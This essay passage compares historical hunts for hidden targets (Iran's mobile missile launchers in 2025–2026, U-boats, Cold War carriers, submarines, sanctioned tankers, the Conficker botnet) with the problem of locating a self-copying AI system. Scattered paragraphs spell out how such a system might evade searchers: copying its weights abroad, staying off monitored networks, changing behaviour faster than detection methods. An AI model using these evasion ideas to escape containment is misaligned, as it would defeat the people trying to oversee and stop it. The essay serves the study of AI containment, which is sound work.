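Even a well-tracked launcher can escape during the 20–40 minutes a long-range ballistic missile takes to arrive. The United States has not built its nuclear missiles to receive new instructions in flight, for fear that an enemy might interfere. The attacker could try to bombard everywhere the launcher might have gone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take up to a dozen nuclear warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that could choose among roads or leave them. Against 100 launchers with a choice of roads, the attacker would need thousands of warheads.

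The two wars over Iran tested much of this reasoning, but not the part about long flight times, because Israeli and American aircraft were often close enough to strike within minutes.

### The June 2025 war

Iran keeps many of its missiles and mobile launchers in "missile cities", networks of tunnels dug into mountains. When Israel attacked in June 2025, Iranian crews had to bring the launchers out through a limited number of entrances, and Israel soon controlled the airspace above them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* attributes that control to Israeli strikes on Iranian air defences over the previous year. After a few days, the Israeli Air Force claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers. It hit some on the move and trapped others by closing the tunnel entrances.

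By the ceasefire on 24 June 2025, Israel had eliminated about half of Iran's estimated 400 mobile launchers, according to a *Foreign Affairs* article by Nicole Grajewski and Ankit Panda, as summarised by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. They argue that Iran's missile attacks in 2024 gave Israel practice, and that Israel applied the lessons in 2025.

The think tank CEPA says this was arguably the first air campaign to succeed against mobile launchers at scale. The number of launchers destroyed is Israel's claim, and crews in 1991 had also produced persuasive video of kills that never happened. But the evidence of an effect was better this time. Iran fired about 500 missiles at Israel during the war, but none of its salvos was as large as the one it had fired in October 2024, and its attacks were less organised.

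Losing half of an estimated 400 launchers in June 2025 would have left Iran with about 200, yet eight months later Israel estimated that it had about 500, including some stationary ones. Iran may have built or repaired launchers very quickly, or dug out trapped ones that Israel had counted as eliminated. The estimate of 400 may also have been too low. Under any of these explanations, Israel had not permanently halved the force, even though it had counted half the launchers as eliminated.

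### Six estimates of what survived in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and this time destroying its missile force was a declared aim. By then Iranian crews had scattered launchers around the country. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran’s ballistic missile crews* (2026) describes them hiding in barns and thickets and under bridges.

On 11 March the head of the Israeli military announced that about two-thirds of Iran's launchers were out of action. *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports that, of about 500 launchers, Israel classed one-third as destroyed and another third as too damaged to use, which left about 160 in working order.

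In early April, Israeli officials estimated that 20–25% of Iran's missile launchers were still operational, while American intelligence agencies thought about half were intact, according to Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*.

American estimates of what had survived rose after Iran and the United States agreed to a ceasefire on 7 April. *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months* (2026), a Washington Post story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, put the surviving share of mobile launchers at about 75%. A New York Times story a few days later, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), put it at about 70%. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that argues for further strikes on Iran's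 missile bases, disagreed, concluding in *Evaluating the Damage to Iran’s Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026) that Iran may have lost about half its launchers.

The table converts each share into a number of launchers, using Israel's total of 500. The conversion is rough because that total includes stationary launchers, while the May intelligence figures cover only mobile ones.

| Date (2026) | Whose estimate | Share remaining | Out of 500 | What it counts | Reported by |
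|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Israeli military | About one-third | 160 | Working launchers only | Vilches Arguello |
| Early April | Israeli officials | 20–25% | 100–125 | Working launchers, without buried ones | Britzky and colleagues |
| Early April | U.S. intelligence | About half | 250 | Intact launchers, possibly with buried ones | Britzky and colleagues |
| 7 May | U.S. intelligence | About 75% | 375 | Mobile launchers that Iran retained | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
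| 13 May | U.S. intelligence | About 70% | 350 | Mobile launchers that Iran still fielded | Oman Observer |
| 26 May | FDD | About half | 250 | Launchers not destroyed, damaged or cut off | FDD |

### Launchers behind sealed entrances

Israeli and American estimates of Iran's surviving launchers in early April probably differed mostly because of launchers shut inside tunnels and caves. Israel did not count these as surviving, while the American count may have included them. Assuming a total of 500 launchers, the estimates differed by about 125 to 150.

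Israel's March figures are close to the American ones from May if damaged launchers count as surviving. Israel's figures of one-third in working order and one-third damaged add up to 67%, compared with 70–75% in the American figures. Both governments could therefore have been looking at similar evidence. A commander expecting an attack that night needs to know how many launchers can fire, but the number that still exist is more useful for judging whether the threat will return.

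If the American figure for April already included buried launchers, digging them out could not have raised it from half to 70–75% in May. Iranian crews may have repaired damaged launchers, or American analysts may have decided that some launchers they had thought destroyed were not. The May figures may also be percentages of a different total. FDD points out that nobody has published a firm prewar baseline for Iran's missiles, and that Israeli estimates tend to leave out shorter-range missiles that cannot reach Israel. A similar count of launchers would leave out the ones that fire those missiles.

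Some of the claims conflict. CEPA reports that the Israeli Air Force said it alone had destroyed more than 300 launchers. If Iran still kept 70–75% of its launchers, it must have started with at least 1,000, twice the Israeli estimate. If it started with fewer, either the survival figure is too high or the 300 included decoys, repairable vehicles or launchers that crews counted twice.

American commanders chose to seal the entrances to many of the tunnels, with mixed results. According to Oman Observer, they had too few bunker-busting bombs to destroy whole sites and wanted to keep some for a possible war in Asia. Aircraft also bombed the bulldozers that Iranian crews were using to dig back in. By early May, American intelligence judged that Iran had regained access to about 90% of its underground missile facilities and that these were at least partly operational. Along the Strait of Hormuz,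 it had regained access to 30 of 33 missile sites.

In June The Irish Times published interviews with people who had lived near the bases during the bombing. A resident of Kermanshah province said missiles were often launched from a site only hours after aircraft had bombed it. Grajewski, who teaches at Sciences Po, thought this meant Iran was digging very quickly, repairing launch equipment or using decoys. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies said the tunnels preserve missiles for later rounds of fighting, if Iran has "enough time and enough shovels".

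The same question of what counts as disabled would arise with an AI system. If searchers disconnect a server but leave the weights on its disk, they stop the system only until someone reconnects the machine. One analyst could fairly count that copy as disabled and another could count it as surviving.

### Early gains and a plateau

By Israeli figures, most of the decline in Iran's working launchers came early. The number fell by about 340 in the first 12 days, from 500 to 160, and by only another 35 to 60 over the next three weeks. The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) reported on 13 March, citing Bloomberg, that the number had hardly changed after a week of intensive bombing. Crews were repairing launchers and digging them out, so the strikes may have been destroying launchers about as fast as Iran brought others back.

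According to Ynet, an Israeli news site, hunters now have satellite pictures, intercepted signals and live drone video, but they still have to catch a launcher during the short time it spends outside its shelter.

Decker Eveleth, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, told The Irish Times that drones could wait above the bases near Iran's western borders and strike launchers as they came out. Bases deeper in the country were harder to suppress, because keeping them shut took continuous operations. Near Yazd, in central Iran, residents said that missiles kept rising from the mountains until the ceasefire.

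The Pentagon preferred to measure success by the number of launches. On 19 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that missile attacks on American forces had fallen by 90%. If all Iranian missile fire fell by that much and two-thirds of the launchers were out of action, each working launcher fired about 30% as often as at the start, because the loss of launchers alone would have cut launches by only 67%. If 75% of the launchers were still usable, each fired only about 13% as often.

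So if fewer launchers were out of action, either the hunt must have done more to keep the others from firing, or Iran must have been holding its fire. FDD thinks Iran was saving missiles and relying more on drones. As in Iraq, a fall in launches is weak evidence that launchers were destroyed. But the fall could still have saved lives, since smaller salvos are easier for missile defences to stop.

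Estimates of Iran's missile stockpile diverged even more than estimates of its launchers. Before the war, Israel thought Iran had about 2,500 missiles that could reach Israel. Ynet's *Iran still has half its missile launchers despite weeks of strikes* reports that Israeli ministers heard around the beginning of April that only 300 to 400 ballistic missiles remained. FDD cites an Israeli Air Force official who put the number that could reach Israel at just over 1,000 on 5 April.

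In November, American intelligence put the stockpile at 1,500 to 2,500 missiles. *Has Iran's surviving missile arsenal changed Trump's war calculations?* (Stephen N R, 2026) also cites an estimate that Iran might be making as many as 50 a month. At that rate, Iran would have made only about 350 since the ceasefire, and the figure the ministers heard would have grown to no more than 750 even if Iran had fired none. The ministers' figure was therefore probably much too low, or left out missiles that Israel could not see, unless Iran had assembled many others from stored parts.

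American officials also had low confidence in the November estimate. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* that confidence in such counts can be extremely low even with all the classified information.

The attacks on factories seem to have done more lasting damage. In *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*, Lamson (2026) counts more than 40 ballistic missile industry sites among the targets struck between 2024 and 2026. The attackers concentrated on bottlenecks such as propulsion, guidance and final assembly. Iran can still assemble perhaps hundreds or even thousands of missiles and drones from parts stored before the war, but it has to rebuild large industrial sites to make new parts in quantity. As in Iraq, the attackers did better against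 fixed targets. However, satellite images in July showed reconstruction at some production sites as well as at missile bases, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran rapidly rebuilds missile sites, key infrastructure despite months of airstrikes* (2026).

The best confirmed number of mobile launchers destroyed in the 1991 air hunt in Iraq is zero. Even if Iran lost only a quarter of its launchers, that would be about 125 out of 500, and the higher estimates put its losses above 200. The Iranian figures are still estimates, without the ground inspections that helped correct the record in Iraq, but it would take an extraordinary error for the true number to be as low as in 1991. Better sensors, helped by control of the air, made mobile launchers much easier to destroy, but some survived, and the sensors did not show how many.

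### What AI-assisted targeting added

AI's clearest contribution was speed. This Is Beirut's *Has Iran Been Militarily Exposed?* cites security experts who say that constant satellite watch, newer airborne sensors and AI-assisted analysis have drastically shortened the time between detection and strike. According to the Irish Times, a crew leaving cover had only minutes to escape the drones and satellites above. In the Iraqi example, an aircraft arriving after five minutes instead of fifty was nearly five times as likely to find a launcher that had driven off, and no search is needed if a drone is already following the launcher.

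None of the counts separates the launchers that software helped to find from the others, so how much AI contributed is unknown. Aircraft overhead, years of Israeli intelligence work and the small number of tunnel entrances would have shortened the hunt even without AI.

Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). If 1% of the entries on a target list were wrong, about ten strikes a day at that pace would hit the wrong place. Doubling the pace at the same error rate would double that number.

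One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and its cause is disputed. Newsweek describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so outsiders cannot tell how much each of these factors mattered, or whether the software played any part.

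If old intelligence was the cause, the failure came at the fix step of the hunting sequence, where somebody has to confirm what a target is. Software that processes existing records faster will repeat their errors unless a person or another program checks the site again. A building on a list needs that check, but a launcher hardly does if a drone is watching it raise a missile. A search for an AI system could involve both kinds of evidence, such as live traffic from a suspicious program and an old record of who rents the server.

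### Would stronger AI favour the hunter?

CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* argues that scholars have relied too heavily on the Scud hunt. It says recent attacks on strategic forces suggest that China's mobile nuclear launchers are much easier to destroy than policymakers might expect. For support, it cites Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who argued in 2014 that American intelligence had tracked Soviet nuclear forces better than scholars assumed.

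The best argument that hunters have the advantage is that a hider has to avoid every sensor all the time, while AI can combine clues that are nearly worthless on their own. Suppose that one vehicle in 10,000 is a launcher, and that each clue (a radar echo, a phone signal, an odd delivery of fuel) is five times as likely to come from a launcher as from an ordinary lorry. A vehicle that shows one clue is still almost certainly a lorry. Five unrelated clues raise the chance that it is a launcher to about 24%, and seven raise it to about 89%. A computer might be able to run that comparison continuously for every lorry in a country, which no human team could do.

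Bracken largely shares this view but says a hider could use AI to generate false pictures, voices and messages that agree with one another. A hunter who combined these misleading clues as in the calculation above would become more confident that a decoy was real.

Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson gave a more technical reason for doubt in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?* (2019). Image-recognition software learns from examples, and there are few good pictures of a rival's launchers in wartime conditions. An opponent can also alter a launcher's appearance to fool the software. The scarcity of examples matters less now, because newer models need fewer of them and Iran's repeated launches gave its enemies plenty. The point about deception still holds. Better software also can't recognise a launcher inside a mountain if no sensor has detected it.

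In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani put more weight on how completely an attack must succeed. An attacker who hopes to escape nuclear retaliation has to be sure beforehand of destroying almost all of a rival's nuclear force at once, including its submarines. If AI gave the attacker an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, the chance of destroying them all would still be only about 37%. To raise it to 95%, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance against each launcher, and could not test that figure without starting the war.

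The campaigns against Iran's launchers fit this argument well. They did great damage, but the two allies could not agree whether a quarter or half of the launcher force had survived. Destroying half of the targets is valuable in a conventional war, but for a government facing nuclear missiles, or searchers facing an AI system that can copy itself, the surviving half could matter more than the half destroyed.

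*Square Peg in a Round Hole*, by the pseudonymous military writer secretaryrofdefenserock, suggests that hunting missile launchers may always be difficult, and treats the war in Iran as a repeat of the campaigns against Germany's V-weapons and Iraq's Scuds. That comparison underrates how much has changed since 1991. But conditions in Iran also favoured the hunters more than conditions in many future hunts would. The Foreign Policy Research Institute doubts that Israel's method would work against China, whose missile forces are larger and more advanced.

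38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) expects North Korea to learn from Iran and use more launchers, more decoys and perhaps many small bunkers instead of a few large ones. North Korea may also send its launchers into the field earlier in a crisis, before an enemy can seal them underground. Its enemies could mistake this move for preparations to attack.

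## Ships and submarines at sea

German submarines (U-boats) in the Second World War could not hide for long and still sink ships, because they had to send radio messages and come to the surface. Allied hunters learned to use both to find and attack them. A launcher crew, by contrast, can switch off its radio and wait in a barn or a mountain tunnel until the aircraft leave.

### What gave the U-boats away

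U-boats attacked the merchant ships that carried supplies to Britain. Many of these ships sailed in convoys with naval escorts. According to *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* (McCue, 1990), the U-boats were really torpedo boats that could dive. Under water they moved slowly on battery power, and they had to surface regularly to recharge the batteries with their diesel engines.

Admiral Karl Dönitz directed Germany's U-boats by radio from land. Captains reported daily and sometimes hourly, and when one found a convoy, Dönitz sent others to join the attack. Gathering many U-boats in one place this way required a steady stream of messages.

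A direction-finding receiver measures the direction a radio signal comes from, which gives a line on a map. A second receiver some distance away gives another line, and the transmitter is near the point where the two cross. The hunters do not have to read the message. The Allies installed these receivers on land and on convoy escorts, whose captains could steer along the line towards a nearby U-boat. Redgment (1995) notes in *High-Frequency Direction Finding in the Royal Navy* that historians have given the technique more credit since more wartime information came out in the mid-1970s.

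Decoded orders could show where a U-boat would be the following week, while a bearing showed only where it was at the time. The Germans enciphered most of their messages on the Enigma machine. British and American codebreakers read many of these quickly, lost that ability for most of 1942 after the Germans upgraded the machine, and regained it for most of 1943. The Allies used decoded messages to sink the tanker submarines that refuelled other U-boats at sea. Each tanker gave about ten boats an extra month on patrol, so losing one hurt the Germans more than losing an ordinary U-boat.

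The U-boats were also searching for convoys, and German codebreakers helped them. An American naval study, *Effect on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence Obtained from Decryption of Allied Communications*, estimates that decoded Allied messages, when they arrived in time, doubled the rate at which U-boats made contact with convoys, and that U-boats probably sank over 60 more ships as a result. Without the messages, the Germans would have needed twice as many submarines, or sensors with twice the range, to get the same improvement.

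Copies of an AI system that work together may have a similar weakness. If they take instructions from one place or report to each other, investigators could follow the traffic from one copy to the rest, even without being able to read it.

### Patrols over the Bay of Biscay

Many U-boats sailed from ports in occupied France and had to cross the Bay of Biscay to reach the Atlantic. McCue lists only four places where Allied aircraft met U-boats often enough to make searching worthwhile: the Bay, the waters near Trinidad, the Straits of Gibraltar and the area around convoys. Even so, early in the war an aircrew could finish a whole tour of duty without seeing a U-boat.

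British planners wanted to make the Bay an "unclimbable fence", a patrolled belt too wide for a U-boat to cross underwater. A boat that could travel 150 km on its batteries, for example, would have to surface somewhere inside a belt 200 km wide. The planners also had to divide their flying between day and night. If they searched only at night, U-boats could safely surface by day. The best division makes surfacing equally dangerous at any hour. An aircraft that can search a strip twice as wide by day as by night should therefore fly twice as much per hour of darkness as per hour of daylight.

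To measure how well the patrols were doing, analysts calculated an "operational sweep rate":

Sweep rate = (sightings × area) / (U-boats present × hours flown)

Suppose aircraft fly 3,000 hours over 300,000 km² of sea that contains ten U-boats on average, and make 20 sightings. Their sweep rate is 200 km² an hour. If the area contains twice as many U-boats the next month and the crews make twice as many sightings in the same flying time, the sweep rate stays the same, because the search has not improved.

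McCue recalculated the wartime rates using Dönitz's own war diary. The patrols had been less productive than Allied analysts believed, because the analysts had undercounted the U-boats in the Bay. The corrected rates were close to those of a completely random search, which Koopman's formula describes. The patrols were still useful because aircraft could keep flying them for years over water that the U-boats had to cross.

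### Measures and countermeasures

By December 1941 U-boats in the Bay of Biscay were surfacing only at night. Some British aircraft had radar, but it lost the submarine in the last mile of the approach, and the crew could not see well enough to attack. According to a 1945 account on the Signals Museum website, a U-boat was extremely hard to see at night except under a clear full moon. In June 1942 the British began using the Leigh Light, a powerful searchlight that the crew switched on for the final approach.

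American patrols near Trinidad show how much timing mattered. In October and November 1942, aircraft searching by eye flew about 470 hours for each contact with a U-boat, those using radar by day about 600, and those using radar at night about 50. The night patrols probably did better because they were in the air when the U-boats were on the surface, though these rates are based on only three, four and nine contacts respectively.

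The Germans responded in September 1942 with Metox, a receiver that warned a U-boat crew of radar. The radar signal reaching the U-boat weakens with the square of the distance, but the echo returning to the aircraft weakens with the fourth power, so the crew could often dive before the aircraft detected them. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of the Atlantic Volume 3 Technical Intelligence from Allied Communications Intelligence* treats Metox as a clear success, at least for a time, but McCue thinks German confidence in it was largely misplaced.

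In early 1943 the Allies introduced radar with a much shorter wavelength, which Metox could not detect, and sightings rose again. The German air force recovered one of the new sets from a crashed aircraft almost at once, but the Germans took another six months to connect it with their submarine losses.

After adjusting two years of monthly figures for the changing length of the day, McCue found that each new device or tactic helped its inventors immediately, but that the advantage began to reverse after six to eight weeks, and neither side gained a permanent lead. The U.S. Navy analysts Sternhell and Thorndike warned in *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (1946) that measures and countermeasures kept overturning all other conclusions about the campaign. A method for finding hidden AI systems could become outdated in the same way, perhaps faster, since a program can change its behaviour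 without waiting for new hardware.

Decoys achieved less in the Bay of Biscay than they later did in Iraq. The Germans released balloons that looked like submarines on radar, but soon stopped using them. An aircrew that investigated a balloon lost only a few minutes of an all-night patrol. False alarms harmed the U-boats more, because a captain who dived unnecessarily travelled more slowly and had less time to recharge the batteries.

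The most effective German response to the air patrols was to stay under water for as much of the crossing as possible. This slowed the crossing and left less time to attack ships, so even many U-boats that the aircraft never found did less damage. According to McCue, this is largely why the patrols were worth flying. By 1944 some boats had a snorkel, an air pipe that let them run their diesel engines just below the surface. That year U-boats formed submerged patrol lines near Ireland. A history published by the Government of Canada reports that 3,360 merchant ships crossed those lines and that the Germans sank three of them and lost 29 submarines.

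### Aircraft carriers that kept quiet

In the Cold War, the Soviet Union needed to find American aircraft carriers because their planes could drop nuclear weapons on its territory. A carrier is over 300 m long and sits on the surface, so it seems an easy target. In the mid-1950s, the U.S. Navy expected its carriers in the Mediterranean to survive less than two hours in a nuclear war.

Angevine's *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Naval War College, 2011) describes how the navy tried to improve on this. A carrier normally sailed inside a ring of escorts, which looked like an unmistakable bull's-eye on radar. Under a plan called Haystack, the escorts spread out and the carrier sailed alone among merchant ships. Crews switched off as many radios, radars and navigation beacons as they could, a practice called emission control. They signalled with flags and lamps and sent written messages by helicopter.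 Other ships sailed close together to look like a carrier group.

In an exercise in March 1957, eight air strikes detected 13 possible targets, but only one strike correctly identified a carrier. Three went after a cruiser and two destroyers that commanders had placed as decoys, and two attacked supply ships carrying oil. Small mistakes could still expose a carrier. In the January exercise, an aircraft found one within five minutes because its destroyers were less than ten miles away. In April, the beacon that pilots needed for landing at night revealed another. Over the three exercises, all but one of the carriers survived for at least eight hours, and half survived for more than 15.

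From 1969 to 1972 the navy ran a second series, called UPTIDE, in which American submarines hunted the carriers and fired simulated missiles. Carriers using ordinary tactics survived for an average of nine hours. In the next phase, the carriers dispersed, kept silent and used decoys, and the average rose to almost five and a half days. Some of the decoys played the sounds of a carrier under water. One submarine crew listened to a decoy for three hours, concluded that it was a heavy warship, and fired two missiles at it.

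The best comparison comes from the last exercise of that phase, in which two submarines failed to detect the carrier *Ticonderoga* for 140 hours. On the final day its crew went back to ordinary tactics, and a submarine targeted it within four and a half hours. The ship and the submarines were the same, so the change in tactics probably explains the difference, though this was a single trial.

Keeping silent made the fleet slower to act. In one UPTIDE exercise, urgent operational messages arrived between ten minutes and more than five hours late. An AI system that avoided network traffic might also be slower to act, since its copies would find it harder to share work or warn each other.

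Americans played both sides in these exercises, and the navy had an interest in showing that its most expensive ships could survive. In 1982, Mintz reported in *Article Critical of Carriers Stamped 'Secret' by Navy* that the navy had classified an unpublished article questioning whether two carriers had survived simulated attacks in a large exercise the year before.

Soviet testimony, however, supports the navy's case. Maksim Tokarev, a former Soviet naval officer, writes that bomber staffs did not much trust reports from satellites or radio interception. In *Kamikazes*, he says that by the early 1980s they planned to send about 100 bombers against each carrier. Solomon's *Deception and the Backfire Bomber* quotes Tokarev's description of at least two cases in which a supply ship took the carrier's place at the centre of a formation. The supply ship had a strengthened radar echo and a working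 carrier beacon, while the real carrier sailed alone elsewhere. To confirm a target, the Soviets would have had to send a few bombers ahead to look at it, with little hope of their return.

The most reliable method was to have a ship follow the carrier within sight and report its position in Morse code. This worked in peacetime, but everyone expected the Americans to sink the ship as soon as a war began. It also worked best when the carriers had little room to move. *Maritime Deception and Concealment* (Solomon, 2013) describes how American ships had to stay near the war zone in the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, and Soviet ships kept them in view. Solomon thinks a fleet in such confined waters might avoid detection for only a few hours, even with every precaution.

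### How a position goes out of date

A ship can move in any direction on the open sea, so a report of its position soon becomes useless. The area to search grows with the square of the time since the sighting, as it does for a Scud launcher after firing. Six hours after a sighting, a carrier moving at 32.5 knots (60 km/h) could be anywhere in about 410,000 km², an area larger than Germany.

Tokarev describes plans for strikes up to 2,000 miles from the bombers' home airfields. At 900 km/h, a flight of that length would take about three and a half hours, during which the carrier could reach any point in an area of about 140,000 km². The bombers therefore needed someone to track the carrier during the flight.

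Searchers can also start from the wrong place. According to an unsigned first-hand account on the naval history site NavWeaps, the carrier *Midway* spent four days of a 1982 exercise in the North Pacific within striking range of a major Soviet base without anyone noticing, while its aircraft flew practice missions in silence. The carrier then revealed its presence in the region by intercepting some Soviet bombers, but the searchers could not locate it for another four days. Once, the Americans sent a plane to meet two Soviet search aircraft far from the ship, and moved the carrier at full speed in the opposite direction. A few hours later, they watched many aircraft search the wrong stretch of ocean.

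Other records do not settle whether the carrier stayed hidden for all eight days. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Enterprise VIII (CVAN-65)* says Soviet Backfire bombers scouted both *Midway* and a second carrier, *Enterprise*, on 30 September and 2 October. The Christian Science Monitor's *US says Soviet bombers ran mock attack on fleet* (1982) reported mock attacks on both carriers on 30 September and 1 October. According to NavWeaps, *Midway* openly joined *Enterprise* after hiding, so the bombers may have found it only then.

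Investigators can't limit a search for software by drawing a circle around its last known location. A terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second, whether the new machine is in the next room or on another continent. Where the software might be depends on which machines it can get into, which investigators might learn from stolen passwords or payment records.

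### Ships without public tracks

Most large ships carry a transmitter that broadcasts their identity, position and course, mainly to prevent collisions. A crew can switch it off or send a false position, and many smaller vessels don't have to carry one.

Paolo and colleagues, in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (2024), measured how many vessels are missing from the public record. They trained software to recognise vessels in radar and camera images that satellites took of the world's coastal waters from 2017 to 2021, then compared the results with the positions that vessels broadcast. They found that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, along with 21–30% of transport and energy vessel activity.

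Some of the vessels missing from public tracking have no duty to broadcast, and others report privately to their governments, so these figures do not mean that three quarters of fishing vessels are breaking the law. The figures do show how much a searcher can miss by relying on what targets choose to report. Global Fishing Watch, which led the study, had mapped broadcasts since 2012. Mongabay's *AI and satellite data map true scale of untracked fishing* (2024) quotes Paolo as saying that the team suspected its maps were missing a great deal but did not know how much or where. The team found out by using a second kind of sensor that needed no cooperation from the ships. A register of AI chips would have the same weakness as the broadcast maps if regulators never compared it with independent evidence such as power use.

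Detecting a vessel is also easier than identifying it. A satellite picture can show a 60 m ship at a certain place, but often not which ship it is or who owns it. The satellites may not return for days, and by then the ship could be far away. Such pictures are good enough to estimate how much fishing goes on, but someone who wants to stop a particular ship needs to send an aircraft or a patrol boat.

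Governments often know exactly where sanctions-evading oil tankers are, because the tankers are huge, load at known terminals and pass through narrow straits. But on the high seas, normally only the country whose flag a ship flies has authority over it. A warship's crew may board a ship they reasonably suspect of having no nationality, which is why false registration matters so much in these cases.

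A ship can keep sailing after authorities have found it. In September 2025 French forces boarded the *Boracay*, a tanker under European sanctions, off France's Atlantic coast because they doubted its claimed nationality. The authorities detained the captain, but the ship sailed again within about a week. That December the U.S. Coast Guard tried to stop another sanctioned tanker, the *Bella 1*, in the Caribbean. The crew refused to let the Coast Guard board, fled into the Atlantic and claimed Russian protection. American forces followed the ship for more than two weeks before they seized it in January 2026.

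An investigator who traces an AI system to a server abroad could be in a similar position. They might find the address in an hour but wait weeks for permission to seize the machine. Unlike a tanker, the system could copy itself elsewhere during that wait.

### Missile submarines

Submarines that carry nuclear missiles remain the hardest targets at sea. Their reactors need no air, so they can stay under water for months. They can receive orders by radio without replying, and their long-range missiles let them patrol almost anywhere in a large ocean. The U-boats of 1944 achieved little when they stayed submerged, but a missile submarine's job is to stay hidden unless ordered to fire.

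Seawater blocks radar and quickly absorbs light, so searchers rely mainly on sound. Sound worked well against the noisy Soviet submarines of the early Cold War, which the United States followed with seabed microphones and its own submarines. Later Soviet boats were quieter. Even a submarine that hunters have found can escape. Time's *Too Close an Encounter* reports that ships escorting the American carrier *Kitty Hawk* tracked a Soviet attack submarine for several days in 1984 and then apparently lost it until it hit the bottom of the carrier.

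Koopman's formula can be used to estimate the scale of an open-ocean search. Suppose a missile submarine is somewhere in 10 million km² of ocean, and a search vessel travels at 20 km/h and can hear the submarine within 5 km on either side. The vessel sweeps 200 km² an hour, so it must search for about 150,000 hours, or 17 years, to have a 95% chance of detecting the submarine. Finishing in one day would take more than 6,000 such vessels, or 100 vessels that each swept a strip about 625 km wide.

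So the sensors would have to either reach much further or become cheap enough for a navy to use thousands of them. Underwater drones might be cheap enough, and AI might pick out faint sounds that human operators miss. But submarine builders would have time to respond, as the U-boat crews did, and making submarines quieter would narrow the strip each drone could search.

Hunters could avoid most of this search by following each submarine from its home port, whose location they already know, but keeping contact is difficult. If they have a 1% chance of losing a submarine on any given day, they will still be following it after 35 days about 70% of the time. With ten submarines at sea for that long, they have only about a 3% chance of keeping track of them all. To raise that chance to 95%, they would have to cut the daily risk of losing each submarine to about one in 7,000.

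## Taking down networks of infected computers

A botnet is a set of hijacked computers under one controller. The computers' owners seldom know about the hijacking. Each computer usually has to contact the controller regularly for instructions. Criminals use botnets to send spam, steal passwords and sell other criminals access to company networks, where the buyers may lock files and demand a ransom.

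Botnets are the closest precedent for an AI system that copies itself onto other people's computers. Some grow through a worm, a program that looks for vulnerable machines and infects them without anyone's help. A single botnet can include millions of machines spread across nearly every country.

### How a takedown works

Defenders first collect samples of the malware, often from bait computers left open to attack. They take it apart to learn how an infected machine finds its controller. The machine usually looks up a domain name, such as example.com, and the internet's directory supplies the address of a command server. Defenders then work out which companies host the command servers, and in which countries.

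Investigators need court orders to seize servers and domain names, unless the companies that run them act voluntarily. Once the defenders control a domain name, they can point it at a server of their own, known as a sinkhole. The infected machines then connect to the sinkhole instead of the criminals' server, so the criminals can no longer send them orders. The sinkhole also records the internet address of every machine that connects, which gives the defenders a list of victims. According to NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation has used this method to redirect nearly 3 million devices infected with malware called BadBox.

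The last step, removing the malware from the machines, is usually much harder, because a few domain names may control a million machines, each owned by a different person.

Defenders also have to keep redirecting the machines for as long as they stay infected. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the U.S. Department of Homeland Security, describes how this failed with a spam botnet called Srizbi in late 2008. After the botnet's command servers went offline, the security company FireEye registered the domain names that the infected machines would try next. This worked for about two weeks, but FireEye could not afford to keep registering names indefinitely, and the criminals regained control.

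### Conficker: blocked but not removed

In October 2008, Microsoft released an urgent patch for a flaw in Windows. Four weeks later, on 21 November, a worm called Conficker began infecting computers that didn't have it. By one estimate, 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

Each infected machine used a formula to generate 250 new domain names a day and tried them all, rather than calling a fixed address. The worm's author, who has never been publicly identified, needed to register only one of the names to send new instructions. Researchers soon worked out the formula and could predict the names, but they had to block all 250 every day.

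In late January 2009 Microsoft, other companies, academics and the organisations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group to block the domain names that computers infected with the Conficker worm would contact. The worm's author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 names a day from 1 April, spread over more than 100 endings such as .com and .cn. Different organisations manage these endings, many in different countries, and the group had less than three weeks to coordinate them. It largely succeeded. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) describes how the group sent 110 operators lists of the names for several months ahead, and automatically checked that each name was blocked before the day the worm would generate it.

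Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so if the author registered one name that the defenders had missed, about 1% of the machines would reach it that day. But if the defenders blocked 99.9% of the names and the author registered the other 50, about 40% of the machines (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would try at least one of them that day.

Two small errors by the group in March 2009, when most machines were still using the list of 250 names, let the author update nearly a million of them to the new version. That version could also pass updates directly between infected machines (peer-to-peer), without using domain names. Some members of the group suspected that the 50,000 names were only meant to waste the group's time. In April, machines with the new version received a program that sold fake antivirus software, and close to a million people bought it.

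Conficker's author never did anything worse with the botnet. Members of the group that tried to block it count this as their main success, and they probably did make large attacks harder. But The Rendon Group adds that the author did not seem to be trying very hard and may have been scared off by the publicity, so Conficker is not a clear test of whether blocking works against a determined opponent.

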